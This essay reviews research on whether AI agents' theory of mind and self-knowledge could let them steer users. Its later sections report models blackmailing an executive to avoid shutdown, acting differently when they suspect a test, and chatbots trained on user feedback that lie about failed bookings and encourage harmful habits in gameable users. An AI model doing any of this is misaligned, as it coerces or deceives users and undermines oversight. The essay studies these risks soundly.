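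In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader sees what the target knows and wants. In the "hidden" version, it has to find out by asking. A persuader that disclosed facts at random would rarely win. If it draws *n* times from the nine facts, with repeats allowed, its probability of disclosing both helpful facts and neither harmful one is

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the probability of avoiding both harmful facts. The bracketed term is the probability that both helpful facts come up, given that the harmful ones don't. P peaks at about 7.5%, with six draws. Moore and colleagues rounded this up to 10% and counted only scores significantly above that as better than chance.

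The 124 human players, recruited online, played 202 hidden games and 199 revealed games. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview played about 200 of each. In the revealed games, o1-preview won 78% of the time and the humans 22%. But in the hidden games, the humans won 29% of the time and o1-preview about 18%, which was not significantly above chance.

The humans' scores were low in both versions, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants had trouble with the instructions. A player may have to keep track of seventeen pieces of information. Some people never won a game, while others won all of theirs.

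o1-preview lost the hidden games mainly because it didn't ask enough questions. In its first message it disclosed 2.3 facts on average, against 0.5 for the humans. The humans asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, and none of the five language models did so in more than 23%. A hint that questions might be useful did not help. When o1-preview first saw an example of a well-played game, however, it won 60% of the time. It won 80% when the rules made it choose explicitly, at every turn, between asking and disclosing.

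These variants had only 20 games each, but they suggest that o1-preview could plan well once it had the information and that it mostly failed to seek it out. This is a narrower weakness than lacking a theory of mind, and a company could remedy it in a product, for instance by having the agent ask new users about their preferences.

### Persuading people without asking

The program is an unusual audience because it responds only to relevant facts. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with o3 as the persuader and then replaced the program with people. In one experiment, these people played a role with assigned likes and dislikes. In another, they acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows how often each persuader won. The results for human persuaders against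 the program are from 2025.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Humans | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | Humans | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | Humans | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 had the same problem as o1-preview. With human targets, it did clearly better than the human persuaders in the revealed games. In the hidden games it did at least as well as they did, but the differences were not statistically significant. It still asked few questions. In the hidden games with assigned values, it asked about the target's knowledge or wishes an average of only 0.4 times per game, but won half of the games.

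Moore and colleagues calculated that if the program had received the same facts as the people did, o3 would have persuaded it in only 2% of the hidden games. People differ from the program in several ways that could explain the gap. They volunteer what they want, and they may go along with the other player if two options look equally good. They also had instructions to listen to the other player. And people can change their minds about what matters. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which seems aimed more at the target's values than at her knowledge of the proposals.

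Judged by their assigned values, the human targets almost never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose better, so they were not simply making mistakes. But in this game, the option the persuader wants is never the best one for the target. Targets earned a dollar each time they chose their best option, and their bonuses averaged nine cents. Human persuaders earned a dollar for each success and averaged 55 cents.

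The revealed games are more relevant to premise 2 than the hidden games. The hidden games resemble a first conversation with a stranger, whereas an agent with a memory store already has notes on what its user knows and wants. With this kind of information in the revealed games, o3 won 65% of them against a target that only the right selection of facts could persuade. This is good evidence that a language model can use an accurate model of someone to change that person's choice, at least in a game with nine facts and three options.

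How much the information helps is less certain when the target is a person. The rise from 43% to 94% comes from only 23 hidden and 18 revealed games. Moore and colleagues had excluded more than half of the 422 games in that experiment because the target's first choice didn't match her survey answers. When they relaxed the exclusions, the difference between o3's hidden and revealed games was no longer significant. With assigned values, the rise from 51% to 66% was not significant either.

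Moore and colleagues think that o3 relies on learned associations between arguments and outcomes, while humans can also reason about how beliefs and desires cause behaviour. They acknowledge that the results fit other explanations, such as poor planning over several steps or difficulty with such an unhelpful conversation partner. Whichever explanation is right, a model that scores low on a theory-of-mind test may still be able to persuade people. For premise 5, only o3's persuasive success beyond what this general ability achieves would count as the effect of a user model.

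### Faking a preference

It is hard to tell what a language model is computing when it persuades someone. Nitay Alon, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, instead studies simulated agents whose reasoning is fully specified. *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) summarises his work on how these agents manipulate each other, what happens when they are too suspicious, and how a simpler agent can deter a more sophisticated one. The games are "mixed-motive" because the agents' interests partly conflict.

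The model of manipulation comes from *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). A buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller watches, guesses how much the buyer likes each fruit, and sets prices. The buyer then buys one of the two. In the first round, the buyer gains the fruit's value *r* minus the distance *d* walked for it, and in the second, the fruit's value minus its price. The two fruits' values add up to 10, as do their distances and their prices.

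A naive buyer takes the apple if r(apple) − d(apple) is greater than r(orange) − d(orange), where r is a fruit's value to the buyer and d is its distance. Because the values and the distances each add up to 10, the buyer takes the apple when r(apple) > d(apple). So if the buyer walks eight steps to an apple, the seller can infer that the apple is worth at least 8 to the buyer and charge just under 8 for the next one. (In the full model, the buyer's choices are slightly random, so the seller infers probabilities.) The seller uses a model of the buyer's preferences to take nearly all of the buyer's gain, without any deception.

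A more sophisticated buyer anticipates this inference. Suppose the orange is worth 9.5 to the buyer and is nine steps away, while the apple is worth 0.5 and is one step away. If the buyer walks to the orange, it gains 0.5, but the seller learns to charge about 9 for the next orange, which leaves the buyer another 0.5, for a total of 1. If the buyer eats the apple instead, it loses 0.5 in the first round. But the seller now thinks the buyer may prefer apples, and suppose it lowers the price of an orange to 6 as a result. The buyer then gains 3.5 on the orange and ends up with 3.

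Alon and colleagues number the agents by how deeply they model each other. The naive buyer has order −1, the seller who infers preferences has order 0, and the buyer who fakes a preference has order 1. A seller of order 2 expects the buyer to fake. When the apple is very close, this seller learns nothing from seeing the buyer take it and doesn't change the prices. A buyer of order 3 tries to counter this but gains little. In this game, most of the advantage comes from being one step ahead of the other party, and further depth adds little. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason about 1.6 levels deep on average, although studies count levels differently.

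These buyers deceive without being programmed to, because they maximise their own gain and can predict the seller's inferences. But Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind leads to deception only when the two parties' interests conflict. The model therefore supports premise 2 but leaves premise 4 open, since it assumes the conflict of interest that premise 4 has to establish.

### Too much suspicion, and a deterrent

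If a user can't reason as deeply as her agent, she might respond by distrusting everything it does. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) examines the downsides of such distrust. Its example is waving to a friend who doesn't wave back. The friend probably didn't see you, but you might conclude that the friend saw you and ignored you, or even followed you to that street to upset you. In each successive explanation, the friend has thought more about you. Alon and colleagues call this overmentalizing, which means interpreting simple behaviour as the product of a more complex mind than the one that produced it.

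In their simulations, a sender repeatedly offers a receiver a share of some money, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. Receivers that expected sophisticated trickery reacted badly to sincere senders and so earned less. A user who treated every suggestion from an honest agent as a trick would similarly lose much of the agent's benefit.

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence that doesn't require the weaker party to understand the trick. It uses the same game, played over twelve rounds. The receiver knows of two kinds of sender: selfish ones, whom a refusal can push to offer more, and random ones, with whom refusing is pointless. A deceptive sender starts with a generous offer, which a selfish sender would hardly ever make. The receiver concludes that the offers are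 random and accepts the low ones that follow. The deceptive sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how much it insisted on keeping.

In the proposed defence, the receiver checks whether the sequence of offers looks typical of any type of sender it knows about, and whether its total earnings are close to what that type would have given it. If no known type passes both checks, the receiver refuses every further offer, even though this costs it money too. A sender that can predict the receiver's behaviour will foresee this refusal. In the simulations, deceptive senders responded by making more varied and more generous offers, which narrowed the gap in earnings. Some of the most demanding senders refused to play unless the checks were lenient. But with strict checks, the receiver also flagged senders that really were random, and lost money by refusing their offers.

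A user could similarly threaten to cancel her subscription whenever her agent's advice turns out worse than she had reason to expect. She would need to know roughly what honest advice would have gained her. The receiver can calculate its expected earnings, but a user who never saw the rival assistant's lower price has nothing to compare her results with. The threat would also have to influence how the agent behaves, which requires that the agent or its maker can foresee her leaving.

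### Theory of mind in the user's service

An agent also needs to understand its user's mind to help her. Suppose she asks it to book the nine o'clock train, which the railway has cancelled. Like Sally, she has a false belief. An agent that tracked only the facts might report that it couldn't make the booking, while one that also considered what she believes and wants would tell her about the cancellation and look for another train that gets her there in time. The agent needs the same ability to handle vague requests. If she asks for "something easier" for her mother's trip, it has to work out whether she means less walking, fewer changes or simpler tickets, and ask her if it can't tell.

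Moore and colleagues list applications that need theory of mind, including recognising what users intend, responding to their emotions and anticipating how events will affect them. Language models already work as tutors, therapists and companions, where misreading a user can do harm. The weakness that MindGames exposed also matters in these roles, since a tutor who explains five things before asking what the student already knows is teaching poorly.

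A user can also welcome an agent's influence. Alon and colleagues note that when two agents share a goal, the one that models the other usually influences it by revealing something it didn't know. The agent that mentions the cancelled train changes its user's plans this way.

Deeper reasoning can also protect the user from third parties. Alon and colleagues compare their seller to online shops that adjust prices to what they infer about a customer. An agent that shops for a user is in the buyer's position. An agent of order −1 would go straight to the product its user wants most and reveal how much she would pay. An agent of order 1 would look at a few alternatives first and might get her a lower price. This would deceive the shop, which raises its own ethical questions, but the user would benefit from the ability that premise 2 describes.

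Building agents that are bad at theory of mind is therefore an unattractive way to protect users. Such agents would misunderstand requests and bargain poorly. They might also still be persuasive, since o3 persuaded people while asking them almost nothing.

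## What an agent knows about itself and what it tells the user about itself

According to premise 3, a self-model gives an agent more power over its user or a motive to use that power. But people use "self-model" and "self-awareness" to mean several things, and each could harm the user in a different way.

Suppose again that a user is thinking of switching to a rival assistant, and that her agent can predict it will list the drawbacks of switching first, as it usually does. The agent has some knowledge of its own dispositions, which helps it foresee its effect on her. Suppose it can also tell from her mail that her leaving would end its job. This is knowledge of its situation, and it gives the agent something to lose. The agent might also tell her that it would miss their mornings together. This is self-presentation, and it could win her trust by making the agent seem to have a mind. An agent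 could write that sentence without knowing anything about itself, because people write such things to each other.

### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model knows things about itself that an outside observer couldn't learn from examples of its behaviour. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its answer would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". They didn't allow intermediate steps, so the model couldn't complete the phrase first and read off the letter. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the phrase to complete and compared the results.

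Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4o improved from 32.6% to 49.4% on tasks it had not seen. It might have learned this from patterns in the examples, so Binder and colleagues also trained models on each other's behaviour. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, also trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted them only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o is the more capable model, so a difference in ability probably doesn't explain the gap. GPT-4o's answers were also predicted more accurately by GPT-4o itself (49.4%) than by Llama (36.6%).

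Binder and colleagues next changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on the answers of another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour. Binder and colleagues suspect that the network computes the answer it would give and then works out the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story.

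The models also had no special insight into their own sycophancy. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time. This matters more to an agent's user than whether a model can predict the second letter of "Fuji", because a tendency to give way under pressure affects the advice she gets.

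Even without special training, some newer models predict themselves better, on average, than other models predict them. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Me, Myself, and π* by asking models to predict a given word of their own answer, foresee their choice in an ethical dilemma, and identify which of several similar questions had produced an answer. In another task, a model wrote indirect clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the same model had to guess it. But the only audience in these tasks was a copy of the model, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model can foresee its effect on a person.

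### Describing a habit acquired in training

Betley and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, to give models a new habit, and then asked the models about it. The examples never described the habit. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) recounts that a model that had learned to write insecure code could still state, "The code I write is insecure".

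*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments with open models. After full fine-tuning, the model that had learned to prefer risky lotteries described this preference in all of its answers. The model that wrote insecure code acknowledged doing so in 82% of its answers.

The remaining experiment used a manipulation game called Make Me Say. The model has to get the other player to say a certain word, such as "ring", without saying it first and without the other player guessing the aim. Bozoukov and colleagues fine-tuned a model to play the game, then asked it questions like "What word do you want the user to say?" Its answers revealed the word 72% of the time for "ring" and 68% for "spring". A language model can therefore describe a covert aim towards its user that nobody described to it.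 This ability could help an agent pursue such an aim, but it could also help an auditor, who might discover the aim just by asking.

These self-descriptions may have a simpler source than a self-model. Bozoukov and colleagues produced most of them without fine-tuning, by adding one fixed list of numbers to the network's activations. A list that pushes the network towards risk might make it both choose the risky lottery and answer "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. The lists for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and the researchers suggest that the model adopts separate "self-aware personas" instead of having a unified awareness of itself.

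Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to trivia questions, or on insecure code, can make it harmful in unrelated conversations. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 this way. The models' average rating of their own harmfulness rose from 0.04 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. After further training on correct answers or secure code, it fell to 0.19.

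Some of that fall was unjustified. After the corrective training, the models trained on trivia still had a rated harmfulness of 0.43, but they rated themselves at 0.14. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt. But a company that relied on the models' own ratings would have thought the problem nearly solved.

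Fine-tuning can also produce a habit that the model can't report. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), a model learned to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but its score for listing its own constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. An agent might similarly learn to play down rival products without being able to tell its user that it does so.

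### Self-reports compared with a guess about AI in general

A model can be right about itself without any special self-knowledge. If most assistants give in when a user insists, a model that answers "I sometimes give in" will usually be correct, just as a person can correctly say "I get irritable when I'm tired" without having noticed it in themselves.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests whether a model predicts its own behaviour from knowledge of itself or from general knowledge of AI agents. The study measured how twelve models behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. The sycophancy test, for example, recorded how often a model abandoned a correct exam answer when the user objected, separately for each exam subject. Blandfort and Pawar then asked each model to predict these rates for itself and for "capable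 AI agents in general". They also tried to predict each model's behaviour from what other models said.

The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 means they didn't track them at all.

| Information given | Model about itself | Model about AI in general | Prediction from other models |
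|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The final column averages what the other models said about themselves in the first and last rows. In the middle row, it shows predictions by Claude Sonnet 4, a separate model that read the same record of past behaviour. In every row, the model's answers about itself were the least accurate. The models differed widely in some of the evaluations, so there were real differences for them to identify. Larger, newer models predicted AI behaviour better, but were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

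The only consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. The models' estimates of their own harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower than those for AI agents in general. In the sycophancy test, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give way, whatever the subject. A user who asks her agent whether it would ever steer her should therefore give little weight to a denial.

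These results seem to conflict with those of Binder and colleagues and of Naphade and colleagues, though the tasks were different. A network may be able to compute its next word before writing it, but it cannot compute in one step how often it gives way across many conversations. To steer a user, an agent would need the second kind of self-knowledge, because it would have to know how its usual way of presenting things affects her over weeks.

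But an agent may not need introspection to predict its effect on the user. The record of past behaviour helped the models in the study, and it helped Claude Sonnet 4 even more. An agent's memory store could contain a similar record. For example, it might note that the user kept her phone contract after a summary that began with the set-up steps, and cancelled her gym membership after one that began with the price. The agent could then use these notes to predict the effect of its next summary, as a stranger reading them could. None of these studies measured how well a model can predict its effect on a particular person, so this part of premise 3 is plausible but untested.

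### Reporting injected thoughts

A model might still have some access to what is going on inside it. If that access let an agent accurately report why it mentioned the set-up work first, the user could just ask it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested for such access in models made by Anthropic, an AI company. In one example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted the activations for a comparison text. The result was a list of numbers that represented "all caps". Adding these numbers to the activations during another conversation is called concept injection.

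The version of the prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. In Lindsey's example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected pattern related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at a suitable layer and strength. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports that they gave no false alarms on the control trials.

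Lindsey stresses that this ability is highly unreliable and that models may make up the rest of what they say about the experience. He also did not directly show that a model represents its own state rather than merely reacting to it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may only be noticing that something is odd, rather than detecting injected thoughts specifically. They added trials that left the activations alone but put an odd instruction in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X." Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, had reproduced Lindsey's pattern: they detected some of the injections and gave very few false alarms. But both reported many of the odd prompts as injected thoughts, and they couldn't tell the two apart even when given a separate answer for each. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude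 models, which might do better.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that a related task is easier than it appears. They disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. The finished model, OLMo 3 32B, was right 89.6% of the time in the most favourable setting. But a linear probe could already find the sentence 98.3% of the time at an early stage of training, when the model's own answers were no better than chance. A probe did better than chance even on a network with random weights. A disturbance evidently leaves an easily detected trace, so a model can report it without a general ability to inspect its own reasoning. When the user asks her agent why it mentioned the set-up work, these experiments give her little reason to trust the answer.

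### An agent that someone plans to replace

Knowledge of one's own situation is a separate ability. *As a Language Model* (2026) mentions the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what language models know about their own circumstances. Language models score above chance on it, and those trained as assistants score noticeably higher. When Binder and colleagues gave the test to models they had trained to predict their own behavior, the models improved on one task that resembled the training but not consistently on the others.

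*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) studied what an agent does when it learns that it is about to be shut down. A language model handled email at a fictional company and could learn from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Many models wrote to the executive and threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

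To blackmail the executive, the agent needed a model of him and a model of itself. It had to know about the affair, infer that he wanted to keep it secret, and predict that a threat might change his decision. It also had to recognise that it was the system he planned to shut down, and that it could send him a message before the deadline. It could get all of this from the inbox and its instructions, without introspection. The blackmail is the clearest evidence for the part of premise 3 about motive, since the agent had no use for the secret until it faced being shut down.

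The agent could behave like this without fearing death. Any goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown, because being shut down would prevent it from reaching that goal. It might also be continuing a familiar kind of story in which a threatened machine fights back, but the executive would receive the same email in either case.

A common objection is that the scenario is contrived. The inbox put the threat and the means of resisting it next to each other, and Anthropic acknowledged that this may have made blackmail an unusually obvious move. The models may also have recognised a test and played along. To examine this, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests it was not just playing along, but Claude reached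 the conclusion itself, so the runs may have differed in other ways. The result also suggests that a model might behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested.

In a summary reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic states that models from every major provider tested showed some willingness to do harm, but that it knew of no such case in real use. Anthropic adds that the scenario involved an imminent threat, and that a model might also act long before a threat becomes pressing.

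That slower behaviour would be closer to the switching case. Blackmail is coercion, and the executive knows what pressure he is under. An agent that leaves a rival's trial offer out of a morning summary also protects its position, but its user never finds out. The experiment shows that a threat of replacement can change what an agent does to a person, but not that agents respond to a distant threat by covertly manipulating the people they work for.

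Some later models still behave this way. Blandfort and Pawar included agentic misalignment among their nine evaluations and excluded any model whose behaviour hardly varied between scenarios. Enough variation remained to score the evaluation, so at least some of the twelve models took harmful actions in some scenarios, though these may have been the smaller models. Asking the models what they would do predicted their behaviour with a correlation of only 0.19, compared with 0.56 for running them on newly written scenarios of the same kind. A company that wants to know how its agent reacts to being replaced should therefore test the agent instead of asking it.

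### Seeming to have a mind

In reports that Yang collected, some companion chatbots sent their users pleas not to delete them. Such a plea works only on a user who thinks, at least for a moment, that the chatbot is someone to feel sorry for. Treating something as having mental states is called mind attribution. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that people who see a mind in an AI system tend to trust it more.

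Yan and colleagues studied what leads users to attribute a mind to an assistant. Language models played both the user and the assistant in 23,400 conversations of up to ten exchanges each. Every simulated user had a goal, such as getting personal advice, and most also had one of 13 assigned characteristics. The assistant was neutral, "prosocial" (told to encourage the user's independence) or sycophantic (told to put the user's comfort first and go along with the user). Half of the assistants also had a few facts about the user, supposedly from earlier sessions.

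A language model then labelled the messages in a sample of the conversations, and a smaller program trained on these labels labelled the rest. Each label recorded who attributed a mind to whom. "I think that's smart" counted as the assistant attributing a mind to itself, and "What do you think?" as the user attributing one to the assistant.

With sycophantic instructions, the share of messages in which the assistant attributed a mind to itself rose by 15.2 percentage points. The share in which users attributed a mind to the assistant rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. Prosocial instructions lowered the share for the assistant by 8.6 points, partly because they barred it from discussing its own feelings, and did not change how often users attributed a mind to it.

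The users' assigned characteristics had larger effects. Attachment anxiety, a worry that others will not be close or caring enough, raised the users' attribution by 13.4 points, being outgoing raised it by 12.1, and an unmet wish for company raised it by 10.2. Memory raised it by 3.2 points on average, but by 9.2 points with one of the models that played the user, partly because this simulated user kept asking how the assistant knew things about it.

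These results suggest that an assistant's claims to have a mind don't win simulated users over, and that the users' own needs matter much more. They don't show that the same is true of people. A simulated user with attachment anxiety is a language model that has been told to want closeness, so it isn't surprising that it sought closeness. The effect also depended on which model played the user, at 24.0 points with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.6 points with GPT-6.1 Sol. Yan and colleagues cite another study, run with both simulated users and real people, in which the AI system's characteristics mattered much more to the people than to the simulated users. They warn that their own result is not evidence that a sycophantic assistant is safe.

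The measure is also broad. An assistant that flatters its user will write "I think that's smart" more often, so part of the 15.2 points may be ordinary praise rather than claims to have feelings. Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot "What do you think?" doesn't necessarily believe that it thinks. When Yan and colleagues left out messages that only asked for the assistant's view, the effect of attachment anxiety fell by about half, although it remained significant.

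For premise 3, studies with people should test what happens when an agent uses its model of the user to choose what it says about itself. An agent with notes about one user's loneliness could tell her that it cares about her, but not say this to a busier user. In the simulations, users with traits expected to increase mind attribution responded no more strongly to the sycophantic assistant than other users did. But that assistant had no instruction to adapt its claims to the user, and the conversations were too short for a relationship to develop.

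### Denying a mind while understanding others

Companies already train many models not to claim consciousness or feelings. In humans, attributing mental states to oneself is part of theory of mind, so a model that learns to deny having a mind might get worse at inferring what its user thinks and feels.

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, tested this on three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Instead of training the models again, they removed an effect of the safety training. Earlier research had found that a model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its activations. If *r* is this direction, scaled to length 1, and *x* is the list of activations at some point in the network, Kim and colleagues replaced *x* with

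x′ = x − r(r · x)

The term r · x measures how far the activations point in the refusal direction, and the subtraction removes exactly that part. The model then stops refusing harmful requests.

When the effect of the training was removed, the models also rated their own agency 2.9 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and their own consciousness 2.1 points higher. If the training had weakened theory of mind, removing its effect should have raised scores on theory-of-mind tests, but the changes on three tests (+2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 percentage points) were not statistically significant.

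In a follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), the same researchers also pushed the activations towards agreement with statements that the model is conscious. On average, the models rated their own minds 2.2 at the start, 4.8 without the refusal direction and 7.0 with the push. Accuracy on theory-of-mind tests again stayed about the same.

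The evidence is limited because the models are small and date from 2024. A change that isn't statistically significant may also still be real. The drop of 4.2 points came close to significance, though in the opposite direction from the one expected if suppressing claims of consciousness made models worse at theory of mind. Kim and colleagues report that when they began the study, suppressing these claims did make all the models they examined worse at theory of mind, and that this changed as new models came out. They regard separating the two as an engineering achievement, so the separation may not hold for every model or training method.

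The models' claims to a mind may not have been specifically about themselves either. They rated their own minds at 2.2 and those of chatbots in general at 2.4 before the intervention, and both at 7.0 after it. Kim and colleagues see a possible sign of self-reference in the models' tendency to attribute more mind to technology and less to animals than people do. But the similar ratings also fit Blandfort and Pawar's finding that a model's answers about itself mostly reflect a view of AI systems in general.

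If the separation holds, a company can stop its agent from claiming feelings without making it worse at understanding requests. This would protect the user from pleas like those of the companion chatbots. But the agent could predict just as well what would keep her from leaving, and it could still put the rival's lower price in the last line while truthfully telling her it is only a program.

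## How training on user feedback can reward targeted manipulation

Premise 4 is that an agent has a reason to steer its user badly, which doesn't follow from its being able to steer her. That reason could come from the way companies train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a person or a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores usually come from paid annotators, but a company can also use its users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up. If users give misleading answers a thumbs-up, this training makes such answers more likely, even if nobody at the company wants them.

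### Rewards that the agent can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose preferences can change, whereas most training methods assume that preferences stay fixed. In this model, a person has a cognitive state θ, which includes the beliefs, emotions and preferences that affect how she judges the agent's actions. Each state has its own reward function R_θ, and the agent's actions can change which state she is in.

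In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, so the first time the system does it, the reward is −100. But afterwards he likes conspiracy theories, and each further one earns +100. Suppose that showing him none earns 0. The system then breaks even after two rounds and is ahead from the third, so it does best by converting him. Its total reward is

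U = R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + …

The system's actions in successive rounds are a₀, a₁ and so on, and Bob's states of mind in those rounds are θ₀, θ₁ and so on. The sum does not penalise the system for changing θ. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks have roughly this objective, because people click on what they like at that moment.

One possible fix is to judge every action by Bob's original preferences, replacing each θ in the formula with θ₀. The system would then not try to change his preferences. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist when he started using it, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and each one either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing.

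People may approve of an influence once it has worked. In another example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health instead, and she ends up contentedly eating fast food. Alice now endorses what the assistant did, but she might have found it horrifying beforehand, so her thumbs-up doesn't show whether the assistant manipulated her.

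A system that cared only about Bob's next reaction would not convert him, because it would never recover the first loss of 100. But Carroll and colleagues warn that a short horizon can create other incentives to influence people. For example, the system can still gain by saying whatever wins approval now.

### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns from such approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained for safety. Other language models simulated the users and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10.

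In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of 160 conversations. The ten with the highest ratings counted as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down. A training method called KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples, then made answers like the first ten more likely and answers like the last ten less likely. Williams and colleagues repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They had prepared about 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot had to learn general strategies instead of memorising replies. It worked in four settings:

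| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes a temptation, such as drinking or gambling, and hopes for encouragement | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim that the booking succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
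| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before the training, almost all of the chatbot's answers were acceptable, except for some in the action-advice setting. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked whether she could take medicine from work, sell it, and replace it when she won. The chatbot called this a temporary loan and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

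The behaviour sometimes carried over to new settings. A chatbot trained only on action advice also lied about bookings, which suggests that it had learned something more general than which habits to encourage.

### The gameable two percent

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Many real people would instead rate a therapist higher for telling them a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy talk experiment with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning a harmful response could get them to give positive feedback, and the rest rewarded good advice.

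The chatbot also received notes on each user, labelled as its memory. For a gameable user, the notes might say that he tended to follow suggestions without questioning them. The notes on other users suggested that they were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the others proper advice. When Williams and colleagues gave it two users who differed only in these character traits, it encouraged the gameable user's harmful habit but helped the other user.

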